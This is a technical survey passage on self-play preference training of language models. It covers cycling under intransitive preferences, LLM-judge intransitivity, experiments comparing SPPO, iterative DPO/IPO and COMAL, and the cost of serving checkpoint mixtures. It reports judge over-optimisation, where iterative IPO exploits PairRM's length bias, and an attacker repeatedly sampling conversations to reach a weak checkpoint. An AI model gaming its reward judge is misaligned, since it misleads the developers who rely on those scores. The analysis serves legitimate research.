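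Training proceeds in discrete steps, and in that setting even recurrence fails. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) prove in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that the policies move away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some responses have probability zero. The result also holds when the players use different or decreasing step sizes, and for other learning rules of the same family.

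*Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) uses the drift to prove that the divergence has no upper bound when the step size is fixed. If the divergence always stayed below some value, the policy would remain in a region that excludes both the boundary and the equilibrium. In that region, each update raises the divergence by at least some fixed positive amount, so enough updates would push it past that value.

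No single response takes over for good. When the game has a single equilibrium that uses every response, and the step is small enough, Cheung proves that at least two probabilities fall below any chosen level infinitely often and each time recover above a fixed level. They can recover because an exact update uses the payoff of every response, including those the policy almost never writes. A run that learns from five sampled responses per prompt would probably never sample such a response, so it could not use its payoff.

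A fixed step size also weakens the theoretical guarantee for the average policy. Cheung points out that the usual analysis then shows only that the average comes within a distance of the equilibrium proportional to the step size, and leaves open whether it reaches the equilibrium exactly. Researchers know more about gradient descent, which adds to the probabilities instead of multiplying them. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, show that with a fixed step in games with two strategies per player, the time averages converge to the exact equilibrium although play never settles. Lazarsfeld (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, studies self-play in larger versions of rock-paper-scissors. For almost all starting policies and a sufficiently large fixed step, the paper proves a regret bound of order √T, which implies that the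 average converges.

### When the policy does converge

The bracket in the divergence formula determines whether a policy can approach an equilibrium. It measures how far the equilibrium's win rate against the current policy is above one half, and it is never negative. When it is positive, it pulls the policy toward the equilibrium in proportion to η. For small steps, this pull is stronger than the outward drift, which is proportional to η².

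If there is a Condorcet winner w, the pull toward the equilibrium lasts until the policy converges. Suppose w beats every other response with probability at least 1/2 + m, where m is positive. The equilibrium policy always produces w, so the divergence from it is −ln πₜ(w). With step size η, the pull is at least ηm times the probability that the current policy produces something other than w, and the drift is at most about 0.31η² times the same probability. Any fixed step below about 3m therefore raises the probability of w in every round, and the policy converges to w. For example, if w wins 60 percent of comparisons with its closest rival, m is 0.1 and a step of 0.3 is small enough.

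A learner that takes large steps can miss a response that beats every other. Suppose a fourth response, d, joins the three-response game and beats each of the others 51 percent of the time, which makes it the Condorcet winner. It is never the best reply to a, b or c, because each of those loses to another response at least 80 percent of the time. A learner that always jumps to the best reply to its latest policy would keep cycling from a to b to c and never write d.

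When preferences come from a single score per response, as in the Bradley–Terry model, a higher-scored response has a higher win rate against any opponent. Each update, at any step size, therefore makes it more common relative to lower-scored responses, and the policy converges to the response with the top score. If several responses share the top score, their proportions relative to each other never change, so the policy converges to a mix of them in those proportions.

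Convergence is guaranteed only in zero-sum games with a Condorcet winner. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that in continuous time the policy can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium, which always plays one response. Most games fall between this case and the three-response game, and their equilibria use some responses but not others. In these games the policy drops the responses that no equilibrium uses and circles forever among the rest. Bailey and Piliouras find the same for discrete steps, except that the policy also drifts outward among the remaining responses.

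Boone and Piliouras illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors and a fourth action, Fork, which loses heavily to the other three. Starting from equal probabilities for all four actions, the policy converges to the equilibrium of one third each for rock, paper and scissors. Starting from (3/16, 5/16, 1/4, 1/4), it approaches a closed orbit where Fork has probability zero. Fork loses by the same amount to each of the other actions, so its presence does not affect the ratios between them. These ratios start at their equilibrium values only in the first run.

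For a language model, this intermediate case is the most plausible one on prompts without a Condorcet winner, since an equilibrium would leave out nearly all possible responses. Training could then improve the model for many rounds, as it drops answers that lose to everything, before the policy starts to circle among the good answers that remain. Early improvement is therefore not evidence that the policy will converge.

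### The same game in simulation

Liu and colleagues ran several training methods on the three-response game. One was mirror descent, which is the same as multiplicative weights under their choice of penalty. In one set of simulations, where the algorithms received exact win rates, mirror descent moved away from the equilibrium, and its equilibrium gap was still in the tenths after about 4,000 iterations.

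In another set of experiments, the algorithms received only the outcomes of sampled comparisons, as in real training, but with enough samples per iteration to keep the sampling error small. Iterative IPO, which trains on pairs of winning and losing responses without assuming that each response has a single score, cycled in the same way. This is expected in theory, because minimising its loss exactly is equivalent to taking one step of multiplicative weights.

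SPPO's update differs slightly from multiplicative weights because Wu and colleagues replaced the normalising constant with a fixed value, but Liu and colleagues found very similar cycling. SPPO's training target omits ln zₜ, which is exactly the amount by which the divergence rises. The drift remains because the probabilities must still add up to one, and rescaling them puts ln zₜ back. In the worked update, ln zₜ is only 0.0046, so SPPO and multiplicative weights would differ very little.

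Iterative DPO (direct preference optimization) also trains on winning and losing responses, but it assumes Bradley–Terry scores. Its policy changed more abruptly in the simulation, jumping between policies that each produced one response almost all the time. The paper suggests that each round converges to a nearly fixed response, and the policy then moves to the response that beats it because the next round's comparisons favour that one. This is close to the greedy best-reply strategy, which fails even on average in this game. Only methods with a term that pulls the policy back settled down.

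These simulations track three probabilities with nearly exact updates, so they mainly confirm the algebra. They leave out the sampling error and approximation that come with language models. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows the same circling for mirror descent in a small example. It also reports experiments with neural networks on Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card poker game, where standard deep reinforcement learning methods had poor last-iterate convergence too.

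## Whether real preferences and trained language models cycle

The policies in the previous section's simulations cycle because the preferences are cyclic and every update is nearly exact. Neither condition has to hold for a language model. A judge may rank the answers to most prompts consistently, and training may stop or damage the network long before the policy completes a cycle.

### Which cycles matter

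A cycle among poor answers is harmless if another response beats them all, because that response is still the only equilibrium. The fourth response added to the three-response game in the previous section plays this role.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the Liu and colleagues who wrote COMAL) proves that, if there are no exact ties, the responses to a prompt fall into ranked groups. Every response in a higher group beats every response in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a group, and an equilibrium uses only the top group. The average policy and the final policy can therefore differ permanently only where the top group holds several responses, which is the same as having no Condorcet winner. With three responses, a cycle exists exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. With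 more, a cycle can occur in a lower group even when there is a winner, so a count of cyclic triples is not enough to tell how many prompts lack one.

### People

Papers on self-play usually cite two old experiments, and Liu and colleagues cite both. In one, Kenneth May (1954) described three imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and asked 62 students to choose between them two at a time. The group preferred the first to the second by 39 to 23, the second to the third by 57 to 5, and the third to the first by 33 to 29. Seventeen students also had cyclic individual preferences. The group's cycle would have disappeared if three of the 33 students who preferred the third partner to the first had chosen the other way.

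Amos Tversky (1969) had participants choose between pairs of gambles from a set of five, in which the odds of winning rose in small steps as the prize fell. Most participants chose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours, but the better odds when they were the two extremes. Tversky presented each pair many times, so slips of attention cannot explain the pattern. However, he had selected the eight participants in a pretest because they leaned this way, so the experiment shows that such people exist but not how common they are.

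Neither experiment involved answers written by a language model, and ordinary preference data can't show whether preferences over such answers cycle. Detecting a cycle among three answers takes judgements on all three pairs, but the version of UltraFeedback from which Liu and colleagues take their training prompts has only one pair per prompt. Even with all three pairs, telling a true 55 percent preference from a tie at two standard errors takes about 400 judgements per pair, or 1,200 per triple. A 67 percent preference would take about 100 per triple. With only a few judgements per pair, people who are close to indifferent would produce many cycles by chance.

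### How likely a Condorcet winner is

Liu, Long and colleagues use a probability model rather than measured preferences. Each of m labellers ranks all n responses by drawing them one at a time, with chances proportional to fixed weights (the Luce model), and a majority of the labellers decides each pair. With three or more labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as n grows. The probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. For three labellers that is 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the probability. The result holds even if just under half of the labellers have arbitrary preferences.

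The theorem has less bearing on language models than its title suggests. Under the Luce model, a response with weight u beats one with weight v in the population with probability u/(u + v). This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the population's preferences never cycle, and the response with the highest weight is the Condorcet winner. The cycles arise only from polling a small panel. If two thirds of people prefer one answer to another, a panel of three will vote the wrong way with probability 7/27, about 26 percent. With thousands of answers, the best one will almost certainly lose at least one such vote.

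This would matter if the training judge were a fixed panel that voted on every answer. But a preference model that learns from many labellers estimates something closer to the population's probabilities. The theorem also requires the weights to stay within a fixed ratio of each other. Most text a language model could write is far worse than its best answer, so it increases n without adding competition.

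According to the paper, if the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses are random, only about 6 percent of the combinations produce a cycle. Cycles in real populations require groups of people with systematically different rankings, as in the three-person example at the start. Liu, Long and colleagues cite one such cycle outside AI, which Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001) found among Danish voters.

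### Judges that are language models

Cycles are easier to measure in automatic judges, which can compare every pair. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, and the answers of 20 language models. For four triples of models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compared the three answers to every instruction. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of instructions on which the verdicts were non-transitive.

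| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Three of clearly different strength | 3.98 | 21.37 |
| One strong, two similar weaker ones | 5.96 | 22.48 |
| Two similar strong ones, one weaker | 3.98 | 22.86 |
| Three of similar strength | 8.45 | 20.87 |

A judge that compared three answers by flipping a fair coin for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo produces cycles at close to that rate. On more than 96 percent of instructions, at least one of its three preferences changed when the answers swapped places, so its cycles are mostly noise.

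GPT-4-Turbo's cycles are harder to dismiss as an effect of answer order. They are more common where order affects its choices more, but some remain on instructions where all three of its preferences stay the same when the answers are swapped. Xu and colleagues suggest that when answers are about equally good, the judge's hidden criteria can work like rock-paper-scissors. Asking the model to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but produced more cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) likewise finds more intransitivity with step-by-step reasoning in pairwise ranking, although the reasoning made the judge more accurate. Reasoning may bring in more criteria, which could create true cycles, or it may just add randomness. The same paper measures an intransitivity rate of 2 percent for GPT-4o when it averages over the judge's possible verdicts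 instead of taking a single one. Its data differ from those of Xu and colleagues, but the lower rate is what one would expect if part of the higher rates is noise.

Whether a cycle is noise depends on whose preferences are in question. The judge's probabilities define the training game. If the judge's verdict changes from one call to the next, the changes average out, and a near-tie in the probabilities can look like a cycle in single verdicts. If the judge makes the same cyclic errors every time, the game has a true cycle, even if no person shares the preference. Researchers who build judges tend to treat both as defects. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes a way to remove such contradictions from evaluator models' training data. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* treats transitivity as a sign of a more capable judge, especially while there is no curated dataset of intransitive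 human preferences.

The small preference models used for training have received less attention. Wu and colleagues stress that their judge, PairRM, can be intransitive, because its score for a pair of answers need not equal the sum of its scores along a chain of comparisons linking them. This makes cycles possible but does not show that any occur, since scores that fail to add up can still put all answers in one order. They do not report how often cycles occur.

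In self-play the competing answers come from a single model and tend to be similar in quality, so the most relevant figure in the table is 8.45 percent, the rate for three answers. With four answers, the share of prompts without a winner is twice that, or about 17 percent, if cycles are as common at the top of the ranking as at the bottom. More candidates would presumably raise it further.

These shares limit the damage from cycling alone. A policy's excess win rate is at most 0.5 on a prompt without a Condorcet winner, and cycling adds nothing to it in the long run on other prompts. If 17 percent of prompts have no Condorcet winner, cycling therefore adds at most 0.085 to the average excess win rate. It adds about 0.03 if the best reply on those prompts wins two thirds of the time. The margins in the three-response game are much wider than that, and GPT-4-Turbo's cycles cluster where answers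 are hard to tell apart.

Cycles on individual prompts also need not carry over to whole models. After averaging over instructions, Xu and colleagues found no three of the 20 models that beat one another in a circle. They found only milder inconsistencies, such as GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tying with each other but beating Claude 3 Opus 72 and 68 percent of the time, respectively.

### Three rounds of self-play

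Wu and colleagues compared SPPO with iterative DPO and iterative IPO over three rounds, starting each from Mistral-7B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4-Turbo compares each answer with one of its own. Because GPT-4-Turbo favours long answers, the benchmark also has a win rate that corrects for length. The table gives this length-controlled win rate in percent and the average answer length in characters.

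| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, win rate | 17.11 | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 |
| Iterative DPO, win rate | 17.11 | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 |
| Iterative IPO, win rate | 17.11 | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 |
| SPPO, length | 1,676 | 1,855 | 2,019 | 2,163 |
| Iterative DPO, length | 1,676 | 1,723 | 2,028 | 2,189 |
| Iterative IPO, length | 1,676 | 1,693 | 2,660 | 2,760 |

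SPPO improved in every round. It did so again from a stronger starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the rate rose from 22.92 to 31.73, 35.15 and 38.77. The other two methods peaked early.

Some of these differences are uncertain. With 805 instructions, the standard error of one win rate is about 1.5 points, so the last step from 26.89 to 28.53, taken alone, is within sampling error. Scores also depend on implementation. The company Snorkel had already released a model trained with three rounds of iterative DPO from the same starting model, with the same judge and the same prompt split. It scores 26.39, four points above Wu and colleagues' own version, a gap as large as the whole decline of iterative IPO.

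Wu and colleagues also had PairRM compare the checkpoints with each other, and for all three methods the newer rounds beat the earlier ones. This doesn't rule out cycling, because a policy that cycles also beats its predecessor every time. Keeping the current policy would win half the time with no KL penalty, so an exact update changes the policy only if the new one beats the current one more than half the time.

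The run from the previous section shows what to look for instead. The table compares its policies after 0, 9, 22 and 33 updates, all on the first lap, and gives the row policy's win rate against the column policy in percent.

| | 0 | 9 | 22 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 44 | 56 | 52 |
| 9 | 56 | 50 | 43 | 60 |
| 22 | 44 | 57 | 50 | 38 |
| 33 | 48 | 40 | 62 | 50 |

Each policy beats the one before it, with win rates of 56, 57 and 62 percent, but the third loses to the first and the fourth loses to the second. A cycle would therefore show up in comparisons between non-adjacent checkpoints. Wu and colleagues report no reversal in such comparisons, but their run of three rounds allows very few of them and is hardly long enough for a reversal to appear.

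A simpler explanation for the decline of iterative IPO is that it exploited PairRM's preference for long answers, as Wu and colleagues conclude. The figures support this. PairRM, the judge used in training, preferred IPO's later rounds, and in round three preferred it to SPPO, while its length-controlled win rate under GPT-4-Turbo fell. IPO's answers became 57 percent longer in the second round, and its win rate without length control rose from 20.77 to 23.38 percent before falling to 22.47.

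SPPO passed a test for over-optimisation, in which a model learns to score well with its judge without improving by other measures. Drawing 16 answers per instruction and keeping the one PairRM ranked highest raised the third-round model's length-controlled win rate, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo, from 28.53 to 32.13 percent, so PairRM's rankings were still useful. But every method lost accuracy on grade-school maths problems, which have fixed answers, so a cycle in preferences cannot explain the errors. Between rounds one and three, the share of problems solved fell from 40.33 to 32.30 percent for iterative DPO, from 43.75 to 37.45 percent for iterative IPO, and from 43.82 to 42.68 percent for SPPO.

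### Longer runs

Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2, for much longer. They split about 60,000 instructions into six parts and used one part per round, so their longest runs, at 42 rounds, made seven passes over the data. They used Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B, a pairwise model whose preferences can be intransitive, as the judge in both training and the final evaluation.

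Iterative IPO improved fastest at first. After the first pass its answers quickly grew longer, and it began to lag behind the other iterative methods because they kept improving. Its published win rates show no fall. Its best and last checkpoints, presumably the same one, both beat the starting model 67.33 percent of the time, the DPO model 62.36 percent and the IPO model 58.76 percent. The win rates therefore don't show the cycling that theory predicts for iterative IPO, although the paper attributes the pattern to instability in the algorithm.

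A clearer decline occurred in INPO, which adds a pull towards the starting model and should in theory converge rather than cycle. The version with the stronger pull had a win rate about seven points lower at its last checkpoint than at its best against each of the same three opponents. Against the starting model, for example, it fell from 77.02 to 70.43 percent. A cycling policy would normally do worse against some opponents and better against others. This is a weak test for cycling, though, because all three opponents are closely related. Liu and colleagues suspect that INPO had converged or begun to overfit.

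The 2026 version of the paper adds 18-round runs with two larger models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. Iterative IPO and INPO both degraded abruptly in the seventh round on Llama but remained stable on Qwen. COMAL, which periodically updates INPO's reference policy, kept improving on both models, and its final Llama checkpoint beat the best iterative IPO checkpoint 60.25 percent of the time.

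The abrupt fall cannot come from cyclic preferences, because the judge in these runs has none. To imitate disagreement among annotators, Liu and colleagues averaged two Bradley–Terry reward models with equal weight:

P(y beats y′) = ½ σ(r₁(y) − r₁(y′)) + ½ σ(r₂(y) − r₂(y′)),

where σ is the logistic function. Write d₁ and d₂ for the two differences in score. The probability exceeds one half when σ(d₁) + σ(d₂) > 1. Since 1 − σ(d₂) = σ(−d₂), this means σ(d₁) > σ(−d₂), and because σ always increases, it means d₁ + d₂ > 0. So y beats y′ exactly when the sum of its two scores is higher. Every prompt has a single ranking, and the response with the highest sum is the Condorcet winner. (If several share the highest sum, they tie.) Liu and colleagues are right that no single Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the averaged probabilities, but a cycle takes at least three equally weighted reward models,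 or two with unequal weights.

Any response that beats the current one under this judge has a higher sum, so even the greedy strategy of always switching to the best reply makes progress and never returns to an earlier response. COMAL's advantage in these runs must therefore come from something other than its handling of intransitive preferences.

Over-optimisation of the judge does not explain the fall either, because the same judge was used to train and grade the models. A model that had learned to exploit it would have scored higher. Overly large training steps are a more plausible cause. To keep iterative IPO and INPO stable on the Llama model after round six, Liu and colleagues had to raise the penalty for moving away from the reference policy from 0.002 to about 0.1, which lowered the peak. COMAL used the weak penalty for the first six rounds and the strong one after that. The paper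 suggests that the Llama model was more delicate because its developer had already fine-tuned it extensively. Round seven is also when training instructions first repeat, so overfitting may have contributed, although the same repetition did not harm the Qwen model.

### Telling a cycle from other kinds of decline

The possible causes of a late decline leave different traces.

| Cause | Verdict of the training judge | Verdict of other judges and tests |
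|---|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences | New checkpoints beat their neighbours, lose to some older ones, and later regain the lost ground | Depends on whether the other judge shares the cycle |
| Over-optimisation | Keeps rising | Falls |
| Length bias | Keeps rising as answers get longer | Falls once length is controlled for, less or not at all otherwise |
| Damage to the network or overfitting | Falls against nearly all older checkpoints | Falls too |

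Iterative IPO in Wu and colleagues' experiment fits the row on length, and the Llama runs fit the last row. The slow progress of iterative IPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model is still unexplained. The judge's preferences there could have been cyclic, but longer answers and poor optimisation would explain the lag equally well. None of these runs shows a checkpoint that loses to an older one and then recovers, as we would expect in a cycle.

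A table of win rates between every pair of checkpoints from a long run would directly test whether the checkpoints cycle. Wu and colleagues published such a table for three rounds. For their longer runs, Liu and colleagues report the average win rate in each round and some direct comparisons. Those comparisons contain no cycle, but they include only one checkpoint of each method and setting, so they could not reveal a cycle within a single run.

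The full table would take little computation compared with training. A run of 42 rounds has 43 checkpoints including the start, which makes 903 pairs, or about 727,000 comparisons on 805 instructions. Training used about 4.2 million comparisons, because in every round the judge compared all ten pairs among five answers to each of 10,000 instructions. The table would also need fewer sampled answers than a single round of training.

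Even a circle in such a table would not prove that the judge's preferences cycle. Suppose a judge ranks nine answers strictly from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). One checkpoint writes answers 2, 4 and 9 equally often, another writes 1, 6 and 8, and a third writes 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of nine matches. Yet answer 9 beats every other answer, so it is a Condorcet winner, and multiplicative weights with small enough steps would converge to it. Averaging over prompts can also create a circle when the judge's preferences on each prompt do not cycle.

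Researchers would therefore also need to check single prompts. They could collect the answers that all checkpoints gave to a prompt, have the judge compare every pair often enough to remove the noise, and look for a top group with several answers. The policy is cycling if the probabilities of those answers rise and fall across successive checkpoints in the order in which the answers beat each other.

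## What it costs to store, sample and score a mixture of models

None of the published runs shows a cycle, but they are too short, or report too few comparisons, to rule one out. A developer who doesn't want to rely on the absence of cycles can deploy the mixture itself, because its guarantee holds even if the checkpoints cycle around the equilibrium forever. Papers on self-play usually reject this option as too resource-intensive, though that depends on what the developer needs from the mixture. Generating a response takes no more computation than with a single model, but computing the probability that the mixture generates a given response takes a pass through every checkpoint.

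### When an average of policies is itself a policy

Swamy and colleagues avoid the cost by assuming a convex set of policies, in which any mixture collapses to a single policy.

The assumption holds when a policy is a full table, with one probability for every possible response to every prompt. Averaging the tables of 42 checkpoints entry by entry gives another table of the same size, whose entries still add up to one for each prompt. This table wins exactly as often against any rival as the mixture, so the developer can delete the 42 checkpoints.

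A language model has no such table, and its fixed architecture (the number and arrangement of its weights) limits the distributions it can produce. For example, a network with a single weight w might give three responses the scores −w, 0 and w. After softmax, the first probability times the third always equals the square of the second, because e^(−w) × e^w = 1. With w = 3 the probabilities are about (0.002, 0.047, 0.950), and with w = −3 they are (0.950, 0.047, 0.002). The average of the two policies is (0.476, 0.047, 0.476). Its first and third probabilities multiply to 0.227, but the square of its second is 0.002, so no value of w produces it.

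A real language model has billions of weights, but its last layer imposes a similar limit. At every position in a text, Llama-3-8B computes 4,096 numbers and multiplies them by a fixed matrix to get scores for about 128,000 tokens. Across positions, the scores can therefore vary in only 4,096 independent directions. The logarithm of an average of several checkpoints' probabilities need not stay within so few directions, so in general no setting of the weights reproduces the mixture exactly. Running all the checkpoints and combining their outputs does reproduce it, but this requires all their weights. A developer can also train one ordinary network to approximate the mixture.

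Without convexity, a developer who wants the average policy from Swamy and colleagues' theorem must therefore keep the model from every round.

### Sampling takes one checkpoint

To sample from the mixture, the developer draws one of its K checkpoints at random and lets it write the whole response. This is exact because it follows the mixture's definition, and only the chosen checkpoint runs.

Several papers describe heavier requirements than this. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call the average policy prohibitive because the developer would have to store every past model and run a forward pass (one evaluation of the network) through each. Wang and colleagues write that a developer would have to maintain "multiple models for joint inference". Liu and colleagues write in a footnote that averaging the outputs of several language models means serving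 them all at once, which to their knowledge nobody has implemented.

All three papers propose methods with a guarantee for the final policy, and they argue for those methods partly by pointing to the resources the average requires. Every checkpoint must indeed be kept ready, since any of them may have to write the next response. But all of them need to run only when the developer wants the averaged probabilities, and a user who asks a question needs only the text. Munos and colleagues make a stronger objection, stressing the memory a mixture needs and the computation required to generate samples from several policies.

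The checkpoints must also generate text with the sampling settings used in training. Services often lower the temperature, which makes probable tokens even more probable, so each checkpoint follows a different policy from the one included in the theorem's average.

### Scoring takes all of them

Many training losses use the log-probability of a response. SPPO trains the network to raise or lower it relative to the current model, while DPO and IPO compare the new model's log-probabilities with those of a reference model. For the mixture, the log-probability is

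ln π̄(y) = ln { [π₁(y) + … + π_K(y)] / K }.

Each term of the sum comes from a different network, so a developer who uses the mixture of 42 checkpoints as a reference model has to run 42 forward passes for each training response.

Averaging the log-probabilities instead is simpler but gives a different answer. Suppose a response has log-probability −200 under one checkpoint and −230 under another. The average is −215, but the log-probability under an equal mixture is −200.7, because the first checkpoint contributes nearly all of the sum. After rescaling, the averaged log-probabilities describe the geometric mixture.

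Running only a random few of the checkpoints is unreliable for the same reason. If the sample misses the checkpoint that gives the response its highest probability, the estimate can be off by tens of nats. The mixture's log-probability is at most ln K below that checkpoint's (3.7 nats for 42 checkpoints), but finding that checkpoint also requires running all of them.

A network can score a finished response in one forward pass, whereas generating a response takes one pass per token. The developer can also load the checkpoints one at a time and save one number per response from each, so only one checkpoint needs to be in memory at once.

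### Mixing next tokens

Some uses need the mixture's probability for the next token. This has an exact form too:

π̄(next token | text) = w₁ π₁(next token | text) + … + w_K π_K(next token | text),

w_k = π_k(text) / [π₁(text) + … + π_K(text)].

Here "text" is the response so far, and π_k(text) is the product of the probabilities that checkpoint k assigns to the tokens in the text. The weights w_k start out equal and change with every token. By Bayes' rule, w_k is the probability that checkpoint k is generating the response, given the text so far.

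Averaging the models' next-token probabilities with fixed equal weights gives a different policy from the mixture. Suppose responses are two tokens long, and one model always writes A while the other always writes B, regardless of the text so far. An equal mixture of the two writes AA half the time and BB half the time. With equal weights at every step, each token is equally likely to be A or B, so AA, AB, BA and BB each appear a quarter of the time, even though neither model ever writes AB or BA. Drawing a new checkpoint for every token gives the same result. With the correct weights, a first token A raises the weight of the model that writes A to 1, so the second token is certain to be A.

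The error can make the policy lose its guarantee. If the judge is indifferent between AA and BB but prefers either of them to AB or BA 90 percent of the time, as it might if A and B were sentences in different languages, the mixture is an equilibrium. But a rival that always writes AA beats equal next-token mixing (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 70 percent of the time. The problem grows with response length. With ten tokens, equal mixing would produce one of the two intended responses only twice in 1,024 attempts on average.

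The correct weights usually concentrate on one checkpoint early in a text. Suppose two checkpoints start with equal weights, and the average surprise of a text is 1.0 nats per token under the first and 1.1 under the second. After 50 tokens the gap is 5 nats, and the weights are about 0.993 and 0.007. From then on, running the second checkpoint is almost entirely wasted work.

The same distinction affects the convexity assumption. Swamy and colleagues define a policy as a rule that gives action probabilities in each state. Averaging two such rules state by state is the equal mixing that produces AB and BA. Their formula for the collapsed policy instead averages the probabilities of whole trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions). A table with an entry for every possible history can express that average because its entries can include the changing weights, but a rule that depends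 only on the current state often cannot.

### One draw per conversation

The developer could draw a new checkpoint for each turn of a chat. The preference game allows this if the judge compares single replies, because the prompt then contains the conversation so far, and Munos and colleagues define policies and preferences separately for each prompt.

Redrawing at every turn has the same fault as redrawing at every token, though, because users care about the whole conversation. One checkpoint might ask a clarifying question first and answer in its second turn, while another answers at once and then asks whether the user wants more detail. If each does this regardless of the earlier turn, a fresh draw at every turn makes a quarter of two-turn conversations consist of two questions and no answer, which neither checkpoint would produce alone.

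Drawing one checkpoint at the start of a conversation and keeping it until the end samples whole conversations exactly from the mixture. Keeping the same checkpoint also saves computation, because a server can reuse intermediate results from earlier turns only if the weights stay the same. A Nash guarantee for conversations would still require a judge that compares whole conversations during training.

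### Gigabytes and idle models

An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. A run of T rounds produces a mixture of T checkpoints, so the table lists the storage needed for several values of T. The last column assumes small adapters instead of full copies.

| Rounds | Why this number | Full copies | One base model plus adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Liu and colleagues' longest run | 672 GB | 21 GB |
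| 400 | Bound first says anything in the 200-nat case | 6.4 TB | 66 GB |
| 40,000 | Guaranteed excess win rate of 0.05 in the 200-nat case | 640 TB | 5 TB |

Disk space is the smaller problem, since even 640 TB fits on 32 hard disks of 20 TB each. A service that must answer within about a second also needs the weights in the memory of its GPUs, the processors that run the models. With 96 GB per GPU, the weights of 42 checkpoints would fill seven GPUs and those of 40,000 would fill about 6,700, not counting the additional memory needed to run the models.

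A large service may be able to serve 42 checkpoints without extra memory. If it already runs one copy of its model on each of 420 GPUs, it can put each checkpoint on ten of them and use the same amount of memory as before. Memory is a problem mainly for a service that would otherwise need only a few GPUs, or for a mixture with more checkpoints than the service has GPUs.

Small services also lose efficiency. A GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory to write one token, so servers spread this work by batching, which means writing the next token of many responses in the same step. All responses in a batch normally have to use the same weights. If 64 users draw their checkpoints independently from 42, they will end up with about 33 different ones on average, so the GPU has to read about 33 sets of weights for every step instead of one.

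Adapters reduce both the storage and the GPU time that a mixture needs. An adapter leaves the starting model's weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each large one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many. At that ratio, each checkpoint takes 125 MB on top of one shared copy of the base model. Responses from different checkpoints can share a batch, because the GPU reads the base weights once and adds a small correction from each response's adapter.

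Storing the checkpoints as adapters requires every round of training to express its update as an adapter. This restricts how far the policy can change, which adds to the update errors that already weaken the bound. If the developer keeps training a single adapter and saves a copy after each round, every copy works with the base model alone, but if each round adds a new adapter on top of the old ones, the forty-second checkpoint needs 41 adapters at once.

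A developer can also keep fewer checkpoints when the policy changes slowly. In the 5,500-round run of the three-response game, a lap takes about 750 rounds. Keeping the middle checkpoint of every block of 100 rounds leaves 55 checkpoints, about seven per lap, and their mixture is almost exactly as hard to beat as the full one. For 8-billion-parameter models, this would cut storage from 88 TB to 880 GB. This works only because neighbouring policies are nearly the same, and nobody knows whether language models trained in large steps would change as smoothly.

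Choosing checkpoints at random does not require such smoothness. If a developer has a fixed list of 1,000 rival policies and draws about 2,000 checkpoints at random from a run of any length, there is at least a 95 percent chance that no rival on the list scores more than 0.05 higher against the sample than against the full mixture. If every possible response is included as a rival, the same argument requires about as many checkpoints as the convergence theorem requires rounds, so sampling saves nothing in that case.

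### Every checkpoint needs a safety test

Any checkpoint in a mixture, including the starting model, may respond to a user, so the developer is responsible for all of them. Testing the mixture as if it were one model gives its average failure rate but can miss a single bad checkpoint. Suppose one checkpoint in 42 gives a dangerous answer to a certain kind of request 10 percent of the time, while the others never do. The mixture fails on 0.24 percent of those requests. For a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure, a tester would need 29 attempts on the bad checkpoint alone but about 1,260 on the mixture.

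An attacker is in a better position than the tester, because the attacker can start new conversations until the bad checkpoint comes up. After 100 conversations, the attacker has a 91 percent chance of having met it at least once. Against an attacker that persistent, the mixture is only about as safe as its weakest checkpoint.

If a test finds a bad checkpoint, the developer can remove it without weakening the guarantee much. Dropping one of 42 checkpoints raises the mixture's excess win rate by at most slightly more than 0.012. The developer must also record which checkpoint produced each conversation, since otherwise nobody could reliably reproduce a reported failure.

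### The mixture as an opponent

Playing against a mixture takes much less memory and compute than deploying one. Munos and colleagues describe fictitious play, in which each new policy is a best reply to the uniform mixture of the opponent's past policies. They list as an advantage of their own algorithm, Nash-MD, that it plays against a single policy, because storing and sampling from several language models takes a lot of memory and compute. But an opponent in the preference game only has to supply responses, not log-probabilities, and responses are small enough to save as text while each checkpoint is current.

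Swamy and colleagues use a simple version of this idea in their experiments with simulated robots and similar agents. Their algorithm keeps a queue of past trajectories, typically 10 to 100, and rewards each new one with its win rate against the queue. They note that this works only without prompts. A language model's answer must be compared with earlier answers to the same prompt, because comparing answers to different prompts is meaningless.

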